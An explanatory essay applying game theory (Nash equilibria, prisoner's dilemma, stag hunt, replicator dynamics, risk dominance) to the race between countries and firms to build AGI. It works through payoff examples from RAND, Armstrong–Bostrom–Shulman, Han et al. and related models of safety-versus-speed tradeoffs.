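# Nash Equilibria as Attractors in the AI Race, and How Well They Predict Danger

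## Nash equilibrium and a two-country AI race

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The mathematician John Nash introduced it in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). Economists have since used it to analyse auctions and labour markets, and political scientists have used it to think about arms races. More recently it has become a standard tool in arguments about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The usual argument is that each company or state might prefer that everyone went more slowly, but none slows down because doing so alone would give a rival the lead.

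That argument mixes claims about incentives, how behaviour changes over time, and what real governments and companies will do. A small model helps to separate them.

### The RAND game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research nonprofit, present a very simple model of the race. The players are two countries, most obviously the United States and China. Each can choose Baseline or Accelerated, and Accelerated means developing AGI faster by giving less priority to reducing risk. Both choose once and at the same time, so neither knows the other's choice. In the wider debate, Accelerated would count as racing and Baseline as restraint, though only mild restraint, since a Baseline country is still building AGI.

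A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. Where chance is involved, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets B, which is what it can still gain by adopting its rival's technology. If both choose the same action, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the Baseline country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, no matter which is first. This shared harm covers misuse of the technology, loss of control over it and instability between great powers.

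Abraham and colleagues don't assign values to these quantities, so this example uses A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10. If both countries choose Baseline, each expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If both accelerate, the odds are the same but each loses c, so each expects 50. If only one accelerates, it expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 10 = 66, and its rival expects 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 − 10 = 34. In each cell below, Country 1's payoff comes first.

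| c = 10 | Country 2: Baseline | Country 2: Accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: Baseline | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Country 1: Accelerated | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what it expects the others to do. Accelerating is Country 1's best response whether it expects Country 2 to choose Baseline (a payoff of 66 rather than 60) or to accelerate (50 rather than 34). An action that is a best response whatever the others do is called a dominant strategy, and both countries have one here.

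Mutual acceleration is therefore the only Nash equilibrium in the table. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) describes an "announcement test" for checking this, in which all the players announce their choices at once and the choices are an equilibrium if nobody wants to reconsider. Two countries that had both announced Accelerated would keep their choices, but if both had announced Baseline, each would want to switch to Accelerated for a payoff of 66.

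Yet both countries do worse at 50 than they would at 60. Mutual acceleration is Pareto-inferior, meaning that another available outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for none. It is the only Pareto-inferior outcome in this table, so the only stable outcome is also the only one that both countries could agree to leave. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has a dominant strategy but all would be better off if none followed it. The name comes from a story by Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, about two prisoners who each have an incentive to confess although both would fare better if neither did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard Raiffa, who ran early experiments on the game, thought economists had probably known long before 1950 that dominant strategies could lead to inefficient results.

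The exact numbers matter little as long as the payoff table has each side's ranking of the outcomes right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point about their own payoff tables in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Any payoffs with the same ranking as 66, 60, 50 and 34 would give the same dilemma.

### Why a stable outcome can be worse for everyone

Rational players can settle on an outcome they all dislike because a Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing its action alone. Mutual acceleration meets this requirement. If Country 1 alone moves to Baseline, its payoff drops from 50 to 34, and the same is true for Country 2. Both countries' payoffs would rise from 50 to 60 if they moved to Baseline together, but the definition doesn't consider joint changes.

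Nash restricted the theory in this way on purpose. *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) assumes that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. Robert Aumann later proposed a stricter concept, strong Nash equilibrium, which also requires that no group of players could all gain by changing their strategies together. No outcome in the table above is a strong Nash equilibrium, because both countries would gain by leaving mutual acceleration together, and either would gain by leaving mutual Baseline on its own.

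A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by 16 and bears a cost of 10, for a net gain of 6. Its rival's expected prize falls by 16, and the rival also bears the cost of 10, for a net loss of 26. When both accelerate, the changes in expected prize cancel out, because each country again has an even chance of being first. Only the cost remains, so mutual racing in this model leaves each country worse off by exactly c.

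### Raising the cost: the stag hunt

Now let c be 20 and leave everything else alone.

| c = 20 | Country 2: Baseline | Country 2: Accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: Baseline | 60, 60 | 24, 56 |
| Country 1: Accelerated | 56, 24 | 40, 40 |

A country that expects its rival to choose Baseline now gets 60 by choosing Baseline too and 56 by accelerating, so mutual Baseline has become a Nash equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is still one as well, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 40 by accelerating and 24 by choosing Baseline. No action is dominant any more, so a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

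The dividing line between the two games follows from comparing a country's two actions. Against a Baseline rival, accelerating pays more if

(1 − x)A + xB − c > 0.5A + 0.5B.

Moving the terms in A and B to one side gives

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

On the left, 0.5 − x is how much a country raises its chance of being first by accelerating alone, and A − B is how much better it is to be first than second. In the example, their product is 0.2 × 80 = 16. This is more than a cost of 10 but less than a cost of 20, so only the cost of 10 gives the prisoner's dilemma.

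Against an accelerating rival, a country does better by accelerating too if

0.5A + 0.5B − c > xA + (1 − x)B − c.

Here c appears on both sides and drops out, leaving (0.5 − x)(A − B) > 0, which holds as long as speed helps and first place is worth more than second. So in this model mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however large c is. If c were 1,000, each country would expect a payoff of −940 from mutual acceleration and −956 from being the only one to hold back, so it would still accelerate. A worse catastrophe can make mutual restraint an equilibrium as well.

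Mutual Baseline can also become an equilibrium without any increase in the fear of catastrophe. If c stays at 10 but speed gives less of an advantage, so that a lone Baseline country is first with probability 0.4, the left-hand side falls to 0.1 × 80 = 8, which is low enough. Raising the runner-up's payoff from 20 to 60 instead also lowers it to 8.

Abraham and colleagues call the high-cost case a coordination game. A more specific name is the stag hunt, a game with two equilibria. Here they are mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both countries prefer mutual restraint. In the story behind the name, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. In the simplest version, a hare is worth the same whatever the others do. In the table above, however, an accelerating country gets 56 if its rival holds back and 40 if its rival accelerates too. Brian Skyrms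 uses the name more broadly in *The Stag Hunt*, allowing for such a difference because a hare hunter may gain when there is less competition for hares. He adds that the resemblance holds if the effect is small, and a difference of 16 points out of 56 may not be small.

The difference affects what the countries could achieve by talking. Mutual Baseline at c = 20 looks like an agreement that would enforce itself, since neither side gains by breaking it alone. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* sets out Aumann's reason for doubting that this is always enough. If each player wants the other to choose a particular action regardless of what it plans to do itself, a promise reveals only what the speaker would like the listener to do. Here, a country planning Baseline gets 60 if its rival also chooses Baseline and 24 if its rival accelerates. A country secretly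 planning to accelerate also does better if its rival chooses Baseline (56 against 40), so both would say "we will hold back if you do". This is one reason to think that verification would still be needed in a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues also argue that cooperation would depend on the two countries being able to check each other's commitments.

### What the model takes for granted

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as mathematically neutral. That seems fair of the algebra but not of the assumptions, several of which directly affect the result. They acknowledge this and list most of these assumptions as limitations.

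Each player in the model is a country acting as a single unit. Firms are not players, because governments in the model guide the pace of development and can always speed it up by moving resources away from risk mitigation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the same simplification in a related model and notes that it leaves out domestic politics. A governing party that faces an election every four years is playing its own game, and its best move in that game may be bad for the country.

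The example also assumes that both countries hold the same beliefs about the prize and the danger, and the result depends on this assumption. If Country 1 instead believes that c is 10 and Country 2 believes that it is 20, and each knows what the other believes, Country 1 accelerates whatever Country 2 does. Country 2 can predict this, and its best response is to accelerate too. Mutual acceleration is again the only equilibrium, even though Country 2 takes the danger seriously enough that mutual restraint would be stable if Country 1 shared its belief.

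In the model, AGI is certain to arrive, and exactly one country develops it first. If AGI instead had a 50% chance of arriving whatever the countries did, every payoff would halve and the rankings would stay the same. The stronger assumption is that neither country can stop or delay its arrival. Baseline changes only who is likely to be first and how safe the result is, so the model can't represent a pause that keeps AGI from being built.

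Finally, one accelerating country brings about the whole of c and a second adds nothing, which is why c dropped out of the comparison above. If a lone accelerator instead lowered both countries' payoffs by 20 and two accelerators lowered them by 40, mutual acceleration would yield 20 each, less than the 24 a country gets by holding back alone, and Baseline would become the dominant strategy. It is hard to say which version is closer to the truth. Two hurried projects presumably carry more risk than one, but the added risk would have to lower a country's payoff by more than 16 points to change its best response to an accelerating rival.

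The equilibrium also depends on which actions the model includes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which sabotage is an option, and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

### Equilibrium, attractor and prediction

Anyone can check that mutual acceleration is an equilibrium by comparing the payoffs in the table. Roussel and colleagues note that the framework shows which outcomes are stable given the players' incentives, but does not predict which strategy the other player will choose.

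An attractor is a state towards which behaviour moves from nearby states under a stated rule of adjustment. The one-shot game has no such rule, and no time in which countries could apply one, so it can't show that countries that start out cautious would drift into racing. Holt and Roth describe a Nash equilibrium as a *potential* stable point of a process in which players adjust to one another. The qualification is needed because Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no adjustment process that meets a few minimal requirements leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. They conclude that the concept is an incomplete description of how players behave in the long run.

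This matters little for the c = 10 table. Acceleration is dominant there, so if both countries keep shifting towards whichever action has the higher payoff, they end up racing no matter where they start. With c = 20, mutual Baseline and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. Abraham and colleagues write that mutual Baseline is then "as stable as mutual acceleration", which is correct in Nash's sense, but the two may still differ in how strongly they attract behaviour and in how many starting points lead to them.

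Predicting that real governments will end up racing also requires that the payoff table match what the people in charge want and believe, and that they act on it. If there are two equilibria, the prediction also needs a reason to expect one rather than the other. *Virtual bargaining* proposes that players choose whatever they would have agreed on if they had been able to negotiate. Abraham and colleagues show that acceleration is dominant when the cost is low, and infer that any attempt to coordinate on mutual Baseline "is likely to fail". That forecast may be right, but the inequality alone doesn't establish it.

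The history of the prisoner's dilemma gives some reason for caution. According to Holt and Roth, the game began as an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at RAND in January 1950 to show that Nash equilibrium would not necessarily predict behaviour well. Their players often managed to cooperate to some degree, as have players in many experiments since. Holt and Roth still think the equilibrium is informative in such games, because cooperation that isn't an equilibrium tends to be hard to keep up. They are more doubtful about situations that arise only once, as many military and political conflicts do. With no earlier play to learn from, each side has to guess what the other will do and what the other expects of it, and these guesses are likely to be imprecise.

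## When an equilibrium attracts play

The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not cover how players reach it, so calling one an attractor requires a rule for how each player changes its behaviour based on what it has seen or expects. The same payoff table can lead to different outcomes under different rules.

### Two rules of adjustment

Under best-response adjustment, each player switches to its best response to what its rival is currently doing. In the RAND game with a shared cost of c = 20, mutual Baseline and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. If Country 1 starts at Baseline while Country 2 accelerates, the result depends on the order in which they move. If Country 1 moves first, it accelerates, which raises its payoff from 24 to 40, and both countries keep accelerating. If Country 2 moves first, it returns to Baseline, which raises its payoff from 56 to 60, and both stay at Baseline.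 If they move at the same time, Country 1 accelerates while Country 2 returns to Baseline, and they keep swapping actions at every step and never reach either equilibrium.

Governments presumably remember more than their rival's last move. Around 1950, George Brown proposed fictitious play, a version of best-response adjustment in which each player responds to the rival's average behaviour so far.

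The replicator equation comes from evolutionary biology and describes gradual change in a large population. Actions that pay more than average spread, and actions that pay less shrink. If p is the share of the population choosing some action, u is the payoff of that action and ū is the average payoff, then

dp/dt = p(u − ū).

With only two actions, u − ū equals (1 − p) times the difference between their payoffs, so the action with the higher payoff becomes more common. The equation describes players who copy each other rather than reason about what to do. If nobody uses an action (p = 0), there is nobody to copy it from, so it never appears, however high its payoff would be.

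### The boundary between restraint and racing

Abraham and colleagues don't study adjustment of this kind, so the following calculation is an addition to their model and not one of their results. Let p be the probability that a country's rival chooses Baseline. Write K for (0.5 − x)(A − B), the amount by which a country raises its expected prize by accelerating alone, which was 16 in the earlier example. Against a Baseline rival, choosing Baseline pays c − K more than accelerating. Against an accelerating rival, it pays K less. On average, then, the advantage of Baseline is

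p(c − K) − (1 − p)K = cp − K,

and the replicator equation becomes

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(cp − K).

The factor p(1 − p) is positive between 0 and 1, so whether p rises or falls depends only on whether it is above or below K/c. At c = 20 this boundary is 16/20 = 0.8. If p starts at 0.7, accelerating scores 2 points more than Baseline, so p falls. This makes Baseline even worse by comparison, and p keeps falling until play reaches racing. If p starts at 0.9, Baseline scores 2 points more and play moves to mutual restraint. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which play moves to it, so here the basin of restraint is everything above 0.8.

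| Shared cost c (with K = 16) | Boundary K/c | Starting points that lead to restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none below 1 | none, unless p is exactly 1 |
| 20 | 0.8 | the top 20% |
| 32 | 0.5 | the top 50% |
| 40 | 0.4 | the top 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | the top 98.4% |

At c = 20, the range of starting points that leads to mutual acceleration is four times as wide as the range that leads to the other outcome, although Abraham and colleagues call the two equally stable. In the last row, where c is 1,000, mutual acceleration is still a Nash equilibrium, but play ends there only if each country starts out almost certain that the other will accelerate.

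Since the boundary is a ratio, halving K moves it exactly as far as doubling c. In this model, a treaty that made speed half as decisive would have the same effect as a discovery that the danger was twice as great. But if both countries are already racing and each is nearly sure that the other will continue, p is close to 0, and lowering the boundary from 0.8 to 0.4 would not change what either country does.

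With only two countries, p makes more sense as the probability each country assigns to its rival choosing Baseline, since it can't be a share of a population. Suppose both start at 0.7. Each finds that accelerating has the higher payoff, realises that its rival must be finding the same, and lowers its estimate. Fully rational governments would follow this reasoning to the equilibrium immediately. The equation fits better if they revise their estimates slowly, as intelligence reports and budgets come in.

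The two countries' estimates can also differ. Suppose that c is 20 and that one country puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 0.9 while the other puts it at 0.7. Under the replicator equation they end at mutual restraint, because an estimate near 1 changes slowly enough for the lower one to climb past 0.8. If each estimate instead moves towards the rival's best response at a speed proportional to the remaining distance (a smooth form of best-response adjustment), the higher estimate drops below 0.8 before the lower one reaches that level, and the countries end up racing. The outcome can therefore depend on the adjustment rule when the estimates differ. When they are equal, any rule that shifts them towards the action with the higher payoff has the same boundary, K/c.

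### Risk dominance and rare errors

A country with no idea what its rival will do might treat the rival's two actions as equally likely. In a symmetric game with two actions and two equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best under that assumption. The concept comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). At c = 20, the expected payoff against such a rival is (56 + 40)/2 = 48 for accelerating and (60 + 24)/2 = 42 for Baseline, so racing is risk-dominant even though both countries prefer mutual restraint. Restraint becomes risk-dominant once c exceeds 2K, or 32, so for any c between 16 and 32, restraint is an equilibrium but racing is risk-dominant.

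In the replicator calculation, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin. A basin of 80% would mean an 80% chance of racing only if countries were equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 1, and there is no particular reason to think they are. It takes experiments to find out whether people behave as if basin size mattered.

Two papers from 1993 strengthened the case for risk dominance by modelling players who make mistakes. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob modelled a population whose members move towards the best response but occasionally choose at random. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* has players respond to a sample of recent play, again with occasional mistakes. No equilibrium is permanent in these models, because enough mistakes close together can push play over the boundary towards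 another equilibrium. Both papers showed that in two-action coordination games, as the error rate shrinks towards zero, play spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Economists call an equilibrium selected in this way stochastically stable.

A simplified version of Young's setting shows why, and how long the long run can be. Suppose c is 20 and each country looks at its rival's last ten moves, choosing Baseline if more than eight of them were Baseline and accelerating if fewer than eight were. Three mistaken accelerations in ten moves are then enough to unsettle mutual restraint, while unsettling mutual racing takes nine mistaken Baselines. If each move has a 1% chance of being a mistake, a given stretch of ten contains three or more mistakes about once in 8,800 times, and nine or more about once in 10^17. With one move per quarter, mutual restraint would typically last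 thousands of years before mistakes broke it, and mutual racing would last many billions of years.

We can therefore learn little from long-run selection of this kind about a race that might be over within years or decades. On that timescale, if errors are rare, countries mostly stay in the basin they began in. But at an error rate of 10%, about one stretch in 14 contains three or more mistakes, so restraint would soon be at risk, while only one in 110 million contains nine or more. The calculation also treats mistakes as independent, which seems optimistic, because a government that misjudges its rival this quarter will probably misjudge it the next.

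Errors don't favour either equilibrium if both are equally hard to leave. *α-Rank*, which describes an evolutionary method for evaluating interacting AI agents, gives the example of the "battle of the sexes", in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria. When mutations are rare, the populations spend equal time at each equilibrium and almost none anywhere else.

### Equilibria that play leaves or never reaches

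The boundary at p = 0.8 is itself a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning that players choose at random between their actions. If each country chooses Baseline with probability 0.8, both actions give the other an expected payoff of 52.8, so neither can gain by changing its probabilities. But if one country chooses Baseline slightly more often, its rival's best response is Baseline, and if it chooses Baseline slightly less often, its rival's best response is to accelerate. Play therefore moves away from this equilibrium on either side, which is the opposite of what happens at an attractor. Other learning rules have the same problem as the replicator equation. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs that, in practically all games, a broad family of learning rules is not stable at such partly random equilibria.

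In other games, play never settles. Lloyd Shapley gave the classic example in 1964, in which two players each choose one of three actions arranged in a circle. The first player scores a point by matching the second, and the second scores a point by being one step ahead of the first. Any other combination gives both nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each action with equal probability. Under fictitious play, however, they usually cycle through the actions, staying at each combination longer than at the one before, so even their average behaviour never converges.

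A weaker guarantee holds for all finite games. Players have no regret on average if no single fixed action would have done better in hindsight. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues cite the folk result that when players learn in a way that achieves this, the overall record of their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This set contains every Nash equilibrium but is usually larger, so many outcomes may remain possible.

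Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that the difficulty goes well beyond particular rules. They studied uncoupled adjustment, in which each player's changes may depend on everyone's behaviour and its own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. This seems realistic for governments, which can often see what a rival is doing without knowing how much it values winning. According to Milionis and colleagues' summary of the result, uncoupled learning can fail to converge even in games with a single Nash equilibrium. It still converges in some games. For example, the replicator equation is uncoupled, and it reaches mutual acceleration when c is 10.

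*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when there are enough players relative to the number of actions each has, a simple rule leads to an equilibrium without randomisation in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. A race between two states, or among a handful of leading developers, probably has too few players for this result to apply.

The impossibility theorem of Milionis and colleagues does not require adjustment to be uncoupled. According to the theorem, there is a game for which no deterministic process meets three conditions. The first two are that the next state depends continuously on the current one and that players at a Nash equilibrium stay there. The third is that some quantity falls whenever play is away from equilibrium, as height does for a ball rolling downhill, and is constant across any connected set of equilibria. Their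 example has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop.

That game is degenerate, meaning it depends on exact ties between payoffs. (The RAND game is degenerate only at c = 16 exactly, where a country facing a Baseline rival gets 60 from either action.) Milionis and colleagues prove that a suitable process exists for every nondegenerate game, but it moves in a straight line toward one chosen equilibrium, so its designer must already know that equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't cover processes with randomness. Even random jumps will eventually land arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, although this may take exponentially long. Milionis and colleagues extend the impossibility result to approximate equilibria in a non-negligible set of games, but only by assuming that players also stay put at every approximate equilibrium.

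*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) argues that the real obstacle to reaching equilibrium is computation. The paper constructs two families of processes that reach equilibrium in nondegenerate games and shows that players could not efficiently compute even the next step, unless some widely held beliefs about the difficulty of computational problems are wrong. It conjectures that the same is true of any process that converges in all games, and explains why standard methods are unlikely to prove this. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposes giving up Nash equilibrium as the forecast and instead studying where a given learning rule leads in a given game, even if it leads to a cycle.

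None of these results undermines the two-country calculation. Biggar and colleagues list several classes of games with proofs of convergence, including potential games. In a potential game, each outcome can be assigned a number so that when one player alone changes its action, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The RAND game is a potential game. At c = 20, the number can be 0 for mutual Baseline, −4 if one country accelerates and 12 if both do. Each profitable move by a single country raises the number, and there are only four outcomes, so countries that make profitable moves one at a time must stop at an equilibrium.

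The potential is highest at mutual acceleration, where each country gets 40, even though each would get 60 at mutual Baseline. In this game the potential is highest at whichever equilibrium is risk-dominant, so a process that increases it does not favor the outcome that is better for everyone. Convergence is also no longer guaranteed once countries have more options. For example, adding sabotage as a third action could allow cycles, depending on the payoffs.

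### An evolutionary model of the AI race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built an evolutionary model of the AI race. A population of 100 developers race in pairs towards "AI supremacy" in some domain, which takes W rounds of safe development to reach. In each round the pair shares a market benefit of 4, and the winner of the race gets a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. A safe developer pays a cost of 1 per round. An unsafe developer pays nothing and in the main example works 1.5 times as fast, but with probability r it suffers a disaster and loses all its gains. An inspector may also catch it, in which case it loses that round's benefit.

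Developers follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. They tend to imitate whoever is doing better. A developer with payoff f copies one with payoff g with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(g − f))), which is one half when the payoffs are equal and rises towards 1 as g − f grows. β sets how sensitive imitation is to payoffs. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random, and Han and colleagues calculate how much time the population spends at each strategy in the long run.

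The result depends on how long the race is. If W is 100, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market benefit hardly matters. Take as the unit what each of two safe developers expects, which is half the prize over W rounds. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and get 1.5(1 − r) each. An unsafe developer racing against a safe one wins the whole prize and gets 3(1 − r), leaving its rival with almost nothing. Universal safety therefore pays better than universal recklessness if

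1 > 1.5(1 − r), or r > 0.33.

For safety to spread, however, it has to be risk-dominant, which requires

1 + 0 > 3(1 − r) + 1.5(1 − r), or r > 0.78.

For a general speed advantage s, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. In this zone, developers would be better off if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. The zone widens with more competitors. With five developers in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94.

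The dilemma zone contains two games. When r is below 0.67, being unsafe is dominant and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.67 and 0.78 it is a stag hunt, in which everyone being safe is an equilibrium but everyone being unsafe is risk-dominant. At r = 0.75, the population becomes safe under the replicator equation if more than 60% of developers start out safe. But *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, reports that with random experimentation the population spends 81% of its time at the unsafe strategy when r = 0.75 and none when r = 0.9.

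When W is a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so payoffs depend almost entirely on the market benefit, and the speed advantage no longer matters to the main thresholds. Without inspections, universal safety gives higher payoffs if r exceeds 0.5, and conditional safety spreads against recklessness once r exceeds 0.25. At r = 0.6, unsafe development takes over in a short race and safe development takes over in a long one. This is because a conditionally safe developer falls behind in the first round, before it starts to match its rival, and so loses the prize in a short race but very little in a long one.

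Between 0.25 and 0.5, the long race has the reverse problem: safety spreads even though recklessness would give developers higher payoffs. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking there. Two features of the model weaken this advice. Their payoff table leaves out the disaster risk that a conditionally safe developer runs after switching to unsafe development. Including it would raise the threshold for conditional safety from 0.25 to 0.5, and without inspections the reverse problem would disappear. They also measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff. They consider disasters that hurt the other developers in the race, but not ones that hurt everyone else.

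Neither criticism undermines the importance of race length. That importance suggests that beliefs about timing could matter as much as timing itself. Han and colleagues warn that advertising AGI as imminent might speed up the race and reduce safety precautions.

A more basic objection is that the model replaces strategic choice with selection. Its developers copy those who did well instead of looking ahead, estimating the danger or trying to work out what a rival will do. Copying requires many races with visible results, but the race to build the first AGI happens once, and nobody can imitate its winner before it is over. Developers in the model also keep learning after a disaster, which they couldn't do after a large enough catastrophe. The model is more convincing for ordinary product launches, where companies can see which shortcuts their competitors got away with.

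The result also depends on which strategies a model includes. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, note that earlier models often left out developers who start unsafe and then respond to their rival's behaviour. In their own evolutionary model, which has a somewhat different payoff structure, this strategy dominates when the maximum risk of disaster is 60% and imitation is fairly sensitive to payoffs.

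Replacing choice with selection affects some results more than others. In the short race with r between 0.33 and 0.67, being unsafe is a dominant strategy, so developers who reasoned carefully about their own payoffs would reach the same outcome as developers who merely copied others. Between 0.67 and 0.78, mutual safety is an equilibrium that careful developers might coordinate on, so the prediction of recklessness depends on assuming that they imitate and experiment instead.

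## The view that racing is the only stable outcome

In the RAND game, racing is the only equilibrium when the shared cost is low. Many people who think the real race works like this also say that even a serious fear of catastrophe wouldn't stop it. Their best argument assumes that developers can give up safety a little at a time and that a small lead decides who wins.

### Trading safety for speed

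According to Roussel and colleagues, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first paper to formalise a race to the bottom in AI. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

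A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake only by going just below s − Δ, and it would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

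s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still wins the race, which is s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. The trailing team chooses s − Δ, which keeps it just behind and stops the leader from adding more precautions.

When e = 0.8, a leader with a small lead of 0.08 has a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. With a large lead of 0.6, its safety level is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. With the small lead, the leader's expected payoff is 0.1 and the trailing team's is 0.02. If both teams took full precautions, the same team would win and their expected payoffs would be 1 and 0.2, so racing reduces each team's expected payoff by nine tenths.

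Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could get there by a ratchet, each cutting its safety a little in response to the other. Starting from full safety, the trailing team drops just below 0.92 and moves ahead. The leader then trims its own precautions by a hair to get back in front, and so on. Each cut pays for the team that makes it until the leader is at 0.1 and the trailing team at 0.02. Under this rule of adjustment, the equilibrium is also an attractor for teams that start out safer. (When e is below 1, there are slightly more dangerous equilibria too, in which the trailing team has cut so far that it would regret winning. The ratchet stops before it reaches them.)

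If the two teams are exactly level, Δ/e is zero, so neither would take any precautions, even if their enmity were so small that each would be almost as happy for the other to win. This extreme result depends on the rule that the higher score always wins, which lets a tiny cut in safety decide the race. In real projects, luck also affects who wins, and no team knows exactly how far ahead it is.

### Competitors, enmity and information

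Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. They treat each team's capability as a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A large μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows any capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level. A small cut of ε then raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

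se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en),

with full safety if this is 1 or more. In the third case, each team knows only its own capability. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for all three cases, with μ = 1.

| Chance of disaster | No capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
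| 5 teams, e = 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

More enmity always makes disaster more likely in this model, and more teams usually do. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams have no information about capability, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. The result applies only to information about capability, so it isn't an argument against transparency in general. The model doesn't cover the case where teams can inspect each other's precautions before choosing their own.

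### Racing when winning is a bad bet

In that model, even a reckless project is never worth less than zero to the team that builds it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), AGI can have negative expected value. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry as a whole puts a larger share into speed, and doom becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

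A made-up example shows how joining a dangerous race can be rational. Ten equal firms are racing, and there is a 60% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 100. Even a firm that was certain to win would expect 40 − 60 = −20. But a firm that stays out while the other nine race still faces the same risk of catastrophe and expects −60. If it joins, it has a one-in-ten chance of winning and expects 4 − 60 = −56. So it joins, although all ten would be better off if nobody built AGI. Dziuda (2026) explains in an article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

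Whether restricting computing power would make AGI safer also depends on the critical number of firms. In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the risk of doom only when the number of firms is above the critical number. With fewer firms, extra resources may make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a similar gap between private and public interests once AI systems are in use. Checking AI agents' work is expensive, so a firm can gain by deploying them unchecked while society bears the risk.

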